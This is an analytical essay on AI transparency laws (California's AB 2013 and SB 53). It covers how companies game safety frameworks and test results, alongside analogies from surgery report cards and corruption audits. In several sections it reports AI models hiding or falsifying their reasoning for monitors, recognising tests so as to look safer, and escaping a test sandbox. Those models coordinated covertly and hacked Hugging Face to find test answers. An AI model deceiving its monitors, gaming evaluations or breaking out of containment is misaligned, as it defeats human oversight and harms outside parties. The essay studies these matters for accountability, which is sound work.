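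The specification gap is the difference between what a law is supposed to achieve and what it makes companies disclose.

| What someone may want to know | What AB 2013 requires | What would answer the question |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer train on my book? | Whether the data includes copyrighted work | A way to check whether a particular work is in the data |
| Did it use my personal information? | Whether the data includes personal information | A way to check for a particular person's information |
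| Does the data represent people like me? | A summary of the sources | A large random sample, or all of the data |

The text of the law supports this criticism. Even full access to the data might not usefully answer the last question, because a developer can correct for unrepresentative data during training. But a vague disclosure can still be worth having. The fracking rules helped neighbours question the right company, and a named data source might similarly help authors question the right developer.

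AB 2013 requires disclosure but names no agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably enforce it through California's general unfair competition law, which carries penalties of up to $2,500 per violation (SB 53's maximum is $1 million). Private parties cannot seek these penalties, and they can sue only if they lost money because of the failure to disclose, which is hard to show.

Full disclosure could help a copyright owner win a much larger lawsuit, so a developer, like a New York employer with a bad bias audit, may find it cheaper to break the disclosure law than to follow it. Shen and colleagues also point to American food labels, which are often cited as a model for AI. In random samples taken in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, but the Food and Drug Administration won only two court injunctions over misleading labels between 1998 and 2008.

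xAI's lawsuit is some evidence that the enforcement gap is smaller than it looks. A company has little reason to fight a law in federal court if it can cheaply ignore it. But xAI may care less about AB 2013's penalties than about stopping other states from passing stricter versions.

The impact gap is the difference between publishing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands. It has the least direct evidence behind it, because there appears to be no before-and-after study of developers' data practices under AB 2013. Evidence from disclosures in other industries, such as hazard labels and water reports, is mixed.

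Shen and colleagues suggest one way disclosure could change conduct. Some AI companies forbid customers to use a model's output to train a competing model, and a developer that has to say how it collected its data may be less willing to break such terms. This is plausible, but the disclosure would have to be specific, and somebody would have to be able to check it.

### Models that stay inside the company

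SB 53 requires transparency reports only when a model is released, so a developer does not have to publish one for a model that only its own staff use. But a large developer's framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments before release and before "extensive" internal use, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The developer must also send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, which are confidential. OpenAI applies its framework to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight.

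Internal models are now among the most important to know about. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. These sources said both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some think the companies should stop training new ones.

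OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that its responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of models. It said it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the start of training for a recent model to improve security.

The public hears about some of what these models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish a risk assessment of the model with the proof. A company can therefore publicise an internal model's achievements while only its own staff and a few state officials see an account of the dangers.

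Unreleased models also carried out the Hugging Face hack, which SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report. The following month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

Reporting duties that apply when a model is released could lead to more activity going unreported. A developer might hold back a model to avoid reporting on it. It might also sell products built on the model without offering the model itself, and then argue that it had not released the model.

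This is possible, but nobody has shown that it has happened. The sources in Mills feared what the models might do and did not say that companies were trying to avoid paperwork. A successful model can earn billions of dollars, so the effort of writing a report is unlikely to keep one off the market. The incentive to withhold a model would be stronger if the report had to include a finding that might frighten customers or help someone sue.

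This effect would be hard to test for. Researchers could measure whether the time between the end of training and release has grown since SB 53 took effect, but companies seldom publish the date training ended, and more dangerous models may need longer testing anyway.

### When secrecy is justified

Some omissions protect the public. A detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help somebody carry one out, and a full description of a company's security could help thieves steal its model weights. Published test questions can also end up in the next model's training data, and a high score may then mean only that the model was trained on the answers.

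Companies have legitimate commercial secrets too. Cofone and Strandburg accept that forced disclosure can let competitors free-ride on a company's investment, though it can also help those competitors build something new. If a deployer reveals how its algorithm makes decisions, some people may manipulate their applications to get a loan or job they should not have. This wastes their effort and makes the decisions less accurate.

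But a company can give the same reasons for secrecy to hide a mistake. Cofone and Strandburg therefore argue that regulators should not take such claims at face value. They would start with error rates and with how errors and decisions differ between groups, because these figures reveal neither trade secrets nor ways to cheat. If the figures looked bad, the company would have to explain them or disclose more.

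This could work well for deployers such as lenders and employers. But the catastrophes that SB 53 covers are too rare for a regulator to measure an error rate, so it would have to rely on tests and near misses.

### Making omissions visible

A fixed template makes omissions easier to notice. In July 2025, the European Commission issued one for the training data summaries that the EU's AI Act requires. When every company has to answer the same questions, readers can see when one leaves an answer blank, which restores part of Grossman and Milgrom's argument. AB 2013 has no template, so a reader may not realise that one company has left out something that another included. However, a template's usefulness depends on its questions, and a company can still answer all of them with generalities.

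SB 53 also requires a developer that redacts a published document to describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, according to A&O Shearman's *California adopts landmark AI law*. But this requirement does not cover a test that the developer never mentions in the document. A law could require developers to list every risk assessment they carried out on a model, including those whose results they withhold, and explain each omission. Such a list would have answered the questions about Deep Think and might have settled some of the dispute over Astra.

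However, a developer could keep the list short by running fewer tests, as Argenziano and Weeds's model suggests. The law would also need to require certain tests or penalise developers for neglecting obvious ones.

A developer could let people ask whether a particular book or photograph was in its training data without publishing the dataset. Shen and colleagues favour research into ways of checking the answers, because at present an outsider who is told "no" usually cannot verify it.

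Regulators can receive information that would be dangerous or commercially harmful to publish. Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. But when reports are confidential, customers, investors and neighbours cannot use them to apply the pressure that seems to have helped in other industries.

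Companies can also leave things out of private reports to officials, as Cruise did in its crash report. Officials had a video to check that report against. To check a report about a model that only its developer uses, they would need access to the company's logs or the right to test the model themselves.

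## Gaming the record: changing documents and test results instead of conduct

A company can make its public record flattering by leaving things out. It can also change the published document or measurement while its conduct stays the same.

Economists explain this with Goodhart's law. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that statistical patterns tend to break down once governments use them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the law its popular form, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

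Suppose a developer gains $20,000 in goodwill for each point its model adds on a published honesty test. Raising the score by making the model more honest costs $50,000 a point, while raising it by training the model on questions that resemble the test costs $5,000. The developer will only train on the similar questions, and the score will rise without the model becoming more honest. If nobody published the score, the developer would have no reason to do either.

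### Death rates for heart surgeons

New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in 1990, first by hospital and later by surgeon. Pennsylvania followed in 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking difficult cases.

The adjustment relied on what hospitals recorded about their patients. Jesse Green and Neil Wintfeld reported in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (1995) that the share of New York's bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Hospitals may have been recording real illness more fully, but recording patients as sicker also improves a surgeon's adjusted rate.

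Surgeons can also turn away patients who are sicker than their records suggest. In this invented example, 90 patients have a 2% risk of dying in surgery. Another 10 have records that look the same, but their risk of dying is 12% with surgery and 20% without it.

| | Surgeon operates on all 100 | Surgeon declines the 10 sickest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths among the 90 healthier patients | 1.8 | 1.8 |
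| Expected deaths among the 10 sickest | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Published death rate | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Expected deaths among all 100 | 3.0 | 3.8 |

The surgeon's published rate falls by a third while total deaths rise by about a quarter.

In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues looked for this pattern in the records of elderly patients across the United States from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania with changes in other states, following both bypass patients and everyone admitted with a heart attack. Surgeons can't choose who has a heart attack, so this wider group includes the patients they turned away.

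After publication began, bypass patients in the two states became healthier relative to those elsewhere. Their hospital bills in the year before the operation, which the researchers used as a sign of illness, fell by roughly 4% to 5%. Surgeons performed more bypasses, but the increase was among healthier patients, whose care became more expensive with little benefit to their health. Care for sicker heart attack patients also became more expensive, and they ended up in worse health. One benefit was that hospitals and patients became better matched. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run.

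Other researchers are more positive. Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among New York's elderly patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally, and that elderly heart attack patients became more likely to have the operation. But choosing healthier patients for surgery would also lower the death rate among those who had it. David Cutler, Robert Huckman and Mary Beth Landrum (2004) found that New York hospitals flagged for high death rates lost about a tenth of their bypass patients over the next year and then improved. Jonathan Kolstad (2013) estimated that Pennsylvania surgeons responded about four times as strongly to learning how they compared with their peers as to the prospect of losing business.

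These findings can all be true. Some surgeons may have avoided risky patients in the early years while others improved their technique, and Dranove and colleagues' data end in 1994. The disagreement is about which effect was larger, which only studies that include patients who never had surgery can resolve.

### Changes that companies do not announce

An AI developer writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it. SB 53 allows large developers to do this as long as they publish and justify any "material modification" (Mayer Brown, 2025). The act does not define "material", and a company can justify a revision without listing every change.

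In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much readers would learn about such changes from the companies' own explanations. Zhu collected the frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one and traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, what triggered it or whether the company "will" or "may" do something, then looked for each change in the company's changelog, announcement or other account of the revision.

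Four of the pairs came from xAI, which published no account of its revisions. The other eight contained 392 material changes.

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only the general subject of the change | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing | 118 | 30% |

If a vague mention counts as unannounced, companies failed to announce 64% of the changes. If it counts as announced, the figure is 30%.

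Google DeepMind's framework had set one danger threshold at AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" compared with 2020–2024. In the next version, the company dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates", but its announcement called the definitions sharper. OpenAI replaced a commitment to keep enabling outside research and government access with an optional clause on third-party evaluation, and did not include this change among the twelve items in its changelog. Meta was more open, stating in its changelog that the response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

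Of 306 changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. This figure exaggerates how much the frameworks deteriorated, because it leaves out the 173 new commitments that companies added. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share falls to about 48% of all changes.

Companies also seemed less open about weakenings than about strengthenings. They failed to announce 70% of weakenings clearly, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Most of that gap comes from weakenings they mentioned only vaguely, since they left out similar shares of both altogether (33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings).

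These figures depend on many judgements about wording. Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of classification and most of the checks, although Anthropic's framework was among those studied. Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, but no other person classified the changes independently. Two other Claude models classified a sample and put the unannounced share at 52% and 55%, compared with Zhu's 58%, so the broad finding does not depend on one model's classifications.

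There is no sign yet that SB 53 has made revisions clearer. The unannounced share was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it. These are too few revisions to judge the law by, and one of the later five was to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the company keeps separate from its SB 53 framework.

Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions, but not for the largest. Readers could not clearly identify 58 of that revision's 86 changes from Anthropic's account of it. Anthropic's SB 53 framework has an itemised changelog, but the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so readers cannot check the changelog against them. A law could fix this cheaply by requiring companies to keep old versions online.

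### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

A company can also change what a commitment means without editing it. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model rated High for cybersecurity. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives or works against the company while its staff are using it. The table entry for this requirement has no exception, but a neighbouring column describes the risk that a model could get around OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

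*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required safeguards. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown. In a note in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it had "recently realized" that its wording was ambiguous and that future versions would clarify the intended meaning.

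In the system card, OpenAI also acknowledges that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI therefore could not show that the model lacked this capability, especially since an earlier, weaker model had already led rankings for completing tasks autonomously. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release.

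The framework's wording supports the Midas Project's reading more than OpenAI's, though not decisively. Elsewhere, the framework links misalignment safeguards to long-range autonomy for models rated High in any category, which supports OpenAI. But if that general rule were the only one, the separate requirement for cybersecurity would be unnecessary. Whichever reading is right, OpenAI published its interpretation in the same document that gave the model its High rating, when a stricter reading would have been inconvenient.

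The California attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May does not contain the disputed requirement. In July, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. According to Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has…*, the models reportedly operated on their own for days, which would seem to meet the long-range autonomy condition, and the Midas Project asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident and would publish a technical report.

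The February system card had disclosed that OpenAI was monitoring its internal models only after they had acted, which OpenAI said could not prevent harm. In November, California sued OpenAI over the July hack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI claims to have learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The February disclosure was accurate, but it did not lead to monitoring that could stop the attack. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, though the title page cites unfair-competition and nuisance laws rather than SB 53. No authority appears to have ruled on the Codex dispute.

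### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

Critics of SB 53 argue that companies write weaker promises when the state can fine them for breaking those promises. Gallagher points to Anthropic's SB 53 framework, which sets out levels of risk but, in Gallagher's reading, attaches no binding safeguards to them. OpenAI's two documents allow a closer comparison because they describe some of the same dangers.

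| Subject | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (for SB 53 and EU rules) |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Do not deploy the model if the remaining risk is unacceptable |
| Wide internal use of a model with high cyber abilities | Safeguards against misalignment | "Appropriate" measures, and the framework covers internal models only in some cases |
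| Loss of control | No main risk category of its own, though OpenAI researches related abilities | Three tiers of danger, mostly exploratory |

The legal document is vaguer about what OpenAI must do but covers a broader range of risks. In it, OpenAI also commits to publishing a changelog of material changes and the reasons for them, which is more than SB 53 clearly requires.

xAI also replaced a precise promise with a vague one after SB 53 took effect. Its August 2025 framework barred the release of a model that lied at least half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time and said the limit did not apply to it, Gallagher reports. A later model scored 49%, just inside the limit. In June 2026, xAI replaced the number with a general statement about acceptable risk, according to Zhu. The new wording refers to "systemic risk", the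 term in EU law, so California's law may not have been the cause.

Two facts give good reason to doubt that enforceability is the main cause of weaker promises. Before SB 53 took effect, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. Companies have also weakened promises that they regard as voluntary. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

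Anthropic removed the promise to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, and its chief scientist cited competition as the reason. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, though he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. This is a version of Goodhart's law. A strict promise to stop work on a valuable model after a bad test result gives the company a reason to avoid that result.

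The evidence suggests that legal duties affect which documents contain firm promises, but it does not show that they reduce the number of firm promises. Vague wording can also be legitimate, because a company that commits to a precise test may find the test useless a year later.

### Choosing tests and settings

A truthful test result can mislead if readers do not know how the developer obtained it. One important setting is the number of attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is

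1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 20% of attempts would score 20% if allowed one attempt and 93% if allowed twelve. Both figures are correct, but the first measures reliability and the second is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

The GPT-5.3-Codex system card reports results over twelve attempts for a set of hacking puzzles, but over single attempts for CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, because OpenAI wanted to measure consistency there. The model scored 90% on CVE-Bench, compared with 87% for its predecessor.

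OpenAI ran only 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges because of technical problems. The model's score on the full set could have been anywhere from about 77%, if it had failed all six missing challenges, to about 92%, if it had solved them all. OpenAI also withheld the applications' source code and descriptions of their flaws from the model, which made the test harder and probably lowered the score.

Refusals can also distort a measure of dangerous knowledge. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking declined to answer or gave only a safe partial answer 30% of the time, which made it look less knowledgeable than it was. OpenAI says it counts these responses as correct when deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. This is a sensible precaution, since someone might find a way to stop the model from refusing.

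There is no sign that OpenAI chose these settings to make the model look safer. It disclosed them and rated the model High even though it was not certain that the rating was right. But a less careful developer could run a test several ways and publish only the most reassuring result. Requiring developers to choose their settings in advance, as the researchers in the Washington body-camera trial chose their analysis, would make this harder.

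### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-chosen test can mislead if the model behaves differently because it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks, but recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. If it behaves normally in the rest, the measured rate of misbehaviour is

(1 − 0.8) × 10% = 2%

A developer that reported 2% would be reporting its test result accurately, but the rate in real use would be five times as high. If the next model recognised 90% of tests, the reported rate would fall to 1% with no improvement in real use. Comparisons between models, such as OpenAI's finding that Astra took fewer destructive actions than its predecessor, are therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often each model recognised the tests.

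Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 often remarked that they might be in a test, according to Anthropic's February 2026 system card for the model. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about whether the model was misaligned without substantial further experiments. A model may also recognise a test without saying so, so counting these remarks probably underestimates how often models recognise tests.

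One remedy is to make tests resemble normal use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the final reply. A model should find it hard to recognise these conversations as tests because they come from ordinary use. OpenAI warns that users' requests change over time and that the original conditions are difficult to reconstruct faithfully. The method also tests only a single reply, so it gives little evidence of what a model would do over several days of independent work.

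### What tests of behaviour can establish

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that better tests of this kind cannot solve the whole problem. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, and they can measure bias or robustness. But they cannot rule out a hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one.

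The strength of this argument depends on how often tests catch a model that is hiding something. Let h be the probability, before testing, that a model has a hidden objective, and d the chance that the tests would expose it. If models without hidden objectives always pass, the probability that a model which passes still has one is

h(1 − d) / [h(1 − d) + 1 − h]

If h, the probability that a model has a hidden objective, is 10% and the tests never expose hidden objectives, the probability is still 10% after a pass. If the tests expose half of them, it falls to about 5%, and if they expose 90%, to about 1%. Tests can therefore be useful without being conclusive, but nobody knows d, the share of hidden objectives that tests expose, for a frontier model.

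Seth and Sankarapu also want evaluators to look inside models. They cite research in which a simple classifier, using a model's internal activity, caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Outside evaluators generally lack the access this requires. Seth and Sankarapu accept that the methods are immature and that, in another case of Goodhart's law, a developer could train a model to look good on internal measurements too.

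Seth and Sankarapu's title overstates what SB 53 requires. The law makes developers describe how they assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries of the results, but it does not require them to prove that a model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu do, though, distinguish between satisfying a law and verifying a claim. The danger is that readers will take a published assessment as proof that the developer's claims are true.

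The best reply to Seth and Sankarapu's argument is that a developer may not need to know a model's goals. It can assume the worst and limit what the model can do through restricted access, monitoring and human approval. Evaluators would then test whether those limits hold, for example by having a model or a team of people try to break them. Seth and Sankarapu answer that this protects people only while the limits hold, and the Hugging Face hack is an example of limits that failed.

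Still, failures are easier to learn from than clean results, because a model cannot fake a tester's success in getting past its developer's safeguards. The GPT-5.3-Codex system card reports that hired testers found six general methods of getting past its cybersecurity filter in 1,375 hours, and that the UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. If the testers had found nothing, readers could not have told whether the filter was strong or the testers had not tried hard enough.

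## When disclosure leads to consequences and when it does not

A company can publish an accurate account of its own failure and face no consequences. *The Uncertain Relationship between Transparency and Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Jonathan Fox, distinguishes merely releasing information from two forms of accountability. Under soft accountability, an institution must also explain its conduct. Hard accountability adds consequences, such as a punishment, compensation for victims or an order to put things right.

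Fox also doubts that disclosure always helps. Some institutions release data that reveals little about how they behave in practice, while others make clear how well they perform and who is responsible. Even clear information works mainly by shaming people, so it may have little effect on those who feel no shame.

When the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without required safeguards, the public got information and then an explanation, but no authority is known to have imposed a penalty.

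### Few readers and scattered victims

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) that disclosure rules require too much of everyone involved. Legislators have to choose the right facts, companies have to present them well, and readers have to find, understand and use them. Readers usually give up early, because the material is technical and they face so many other disclosures.

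For *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (2014), Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked the browsing of 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider write mainly about consumers, patients and borrowers, who each have to read a document before making a decision. A safety framework can work with far fewer readers, because one specialist at a watchdog group can spot a broken promise and tell everyone else, as the Midas Project has tried to do. But specialists need a reason to do this work and someone who will act on what they find.

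The potential victims of a rare catastrophe are too scattered to provide much of either. Suppose a careless practice creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would cost 40 million Californians a total of $10 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, but only 25 cents per person. Nobody would spend an afternoon reading a safety framework to save 25 cents, even though Californians as a group would gain from paying someone to read it.

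A public authority can read the disclosures for them if it has the staff and expertise. New York City's consumer department had neither when it began enforcing the law on hiring tools. California's attorney general has many more lawyers, but SB 53 does not provide for routine inspections of developers' models or logs.

### Audits in Indonesia and Brazil

Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) compared government audits with monitoring by the public in a randomized trial in 608 Indonesian villages. Each village was about to build a road with money from a national development programme. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of such projects. In some villages, officials learned before building began that auditors would certainly check theirs.

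In other villages, Olken encouraged residents to do the monitoring. His team sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for their spending. In some villages, residents also received anonymous comment forms, and officials read out a summary of the answers at the meetings.

To measure theft, engineers dug samples from the finished roads and estimated how much material the builders had used. The researchers also collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. They then compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village had reported spending.

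About 28% of the spending was missing without the promise of an audit, compared with about 19% with it. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but had little effect on total missing spending. They reduced missing wages but not missing materials, and materials made up about three-quarters of the cost.

Public monitoring worked for wages only, probably because workers know when they are underpaid and have a personal reason to complain. Residents can't easily tell how much gravel is in a road, and they all share the loss. Most AI safety failures are more like missing gravel, since outsiders can't see them and no one person loses much.

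The chance of an audit rose 25-fold, yet missing spending fell by only about a third. Olken suggests this was partly because auditors mostly found breaches of procedure, which seldom support a prosecution. Officials who expected an audit also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which was harder to punish. Villagers heard the audit results at a public meeting, so the trial does not separate the effect of fearing the government from that of fearing the neighbours.

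Since 2003, Brazil's federal government has used a public lottery to choose which towns to audit. The lottery sometimes picked the same town twice, so in *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (2018), Eric Avis, Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan could compare previously audited towns with towns receiving their first audit. Corruption was 8% lower in the previously audited towns, and these towns were 20% more likely to face later legal action over corruption, such as a police raid or a conviction.

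| | Indonesia | Brazil |
|---|---|---|
| What differed between the groups | Whether officials knew that an audit was certain | Whether auditors had visited before |
| Measure of misconduct | Engineers' and researchers' estimates of missing spending | Irregularities that auditors found |
| Result | Missing spending fell from about 28% to 19% | Corruption was 8% lower |

The percentages are not directly comparable because Olken measured the effect of expecting an audit, while Avis and colleagues measured the effect that persisted after one. Avis and colleagues used a mathematical model of how mayors behave to attribute most of the reduction to a greater fear of legal and other consequences outside elections. That conclusion depends on the model, and mayors who had been audited may also have learned what auditors look for.

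In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan found that publishing audit results before an election made Brazilian voters less likely to re-elect corrupt mayors, especially where a local radio station could spread the news. Public disclosure can therefore lead to a sanction, but in this case independent auditors had first established the facts.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented test of these ideas in AI began with an accident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit security flaws. The company had reduced the models' usual safeguards to measure their full abilities and believed the test environment was isolated from the internet.

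The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages and divide the work. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days and accessed five customer datasets. Many agents already had the correct answers but kept going because they wrongly believed that the grader would require more.

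| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents overload an internal service, then repairs the service and resumes testing |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI investigates an internal alert and connects its models to the intrusion |
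| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| 3 August | Fifteen state attorneys general write to OpenAI |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report; METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, publish an independent one |
| 30 September | California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI |

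The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had noticed some of them in May. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered a faster response.

Accounts differ on how OpenAI learned that its models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own security team had discovered the activity. The California Attorney General writes in the complaint that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), with 14 counterparts, stated that Hugging Face had detected the intrusion independently and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible. In all three accounts, OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening.

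### Why SB 53 did not require a report

Politico reported that the incident fell outside SB 53's disclosure rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is probably because nobody is known to have been hurt.

Late amendments to SB 53 narrowed some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The original wording might have covered the hack. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, has called the gap a mistake, Pho reports. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

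Even with a broader definition, the public would not have learned of this hack sooner. SB 53 usually requires a report within 15 days of discovery, which would have been about 4 August, and the report would have been confidential. OpenAI announced its involvement the day after making the connection.

If a broader duty had made an agent's unauthorised internet access reportable in May, the state could have heard about it by mid-June, a month before the attack. But OpenAI would first have had to recognise the event as serious, and it says its leaders did not.

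### The investigation and the lawsuit

The 15 attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop running this kind of test. Later in August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

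California's suit rests on two older bodies of law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public-nuisance law covers interference with rights the public shares. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and misled people about its precautions. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

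Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had made only 27 of these incidents public, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. If both figures use the same definition, OpenAI had left about two-thirds of the incidents undisclosed. The complaint describes several other attacks, including one on foreign government databases of health information. Bonta accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages, and of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows about.

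No court has ruled on these claims. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports, the stronger safeguards and OpenAI's cooperation with Bonta's office.

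The financial risk to OpenAI depends on what counts as a violation. If each incident counts as one, 80 incidents would cost $400,000, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. But California courts can also count each misleading communication as a violation. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic implants, under this law and a related one on false advertising. A court order that restricted OpenAI's testing could cost even more.

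The suit relies partly on OpenAI's statements that it monitored its models and tested them in secure conditions. Without them, it would be harder to argue that OpenAI had misled anyone. Disclosure can therefore lead to a sanction indirectly, by giving prosecutors a statement to compare with the facts. That risk can also give other companies a reason to make fewer statements.

### What changed at OpenAI

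OpenAI restricted access to the research model that drove most of the attack, tightened its controls on internet access, and paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, on its latest models intended for release. The pause lasted two weeks, The Next Web reports, and OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in late August.

OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its most capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in this kind of training or in evaluations. Severe alerts go straight to staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what to look for.

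These are substantial changes in conduct, and SB 53's reporting duty did not cause them. Four other explanations are possible.

OpenAI probably made its announcement quickly because the victim, Hugging Face, had publicly reported the attack five days earlier. OpenAI had good reason to expect that someone would trace the attack back to it. After the announcement, security researchers and much of the AI industry pressed OpenAI to share more, according to Fortune (2026).

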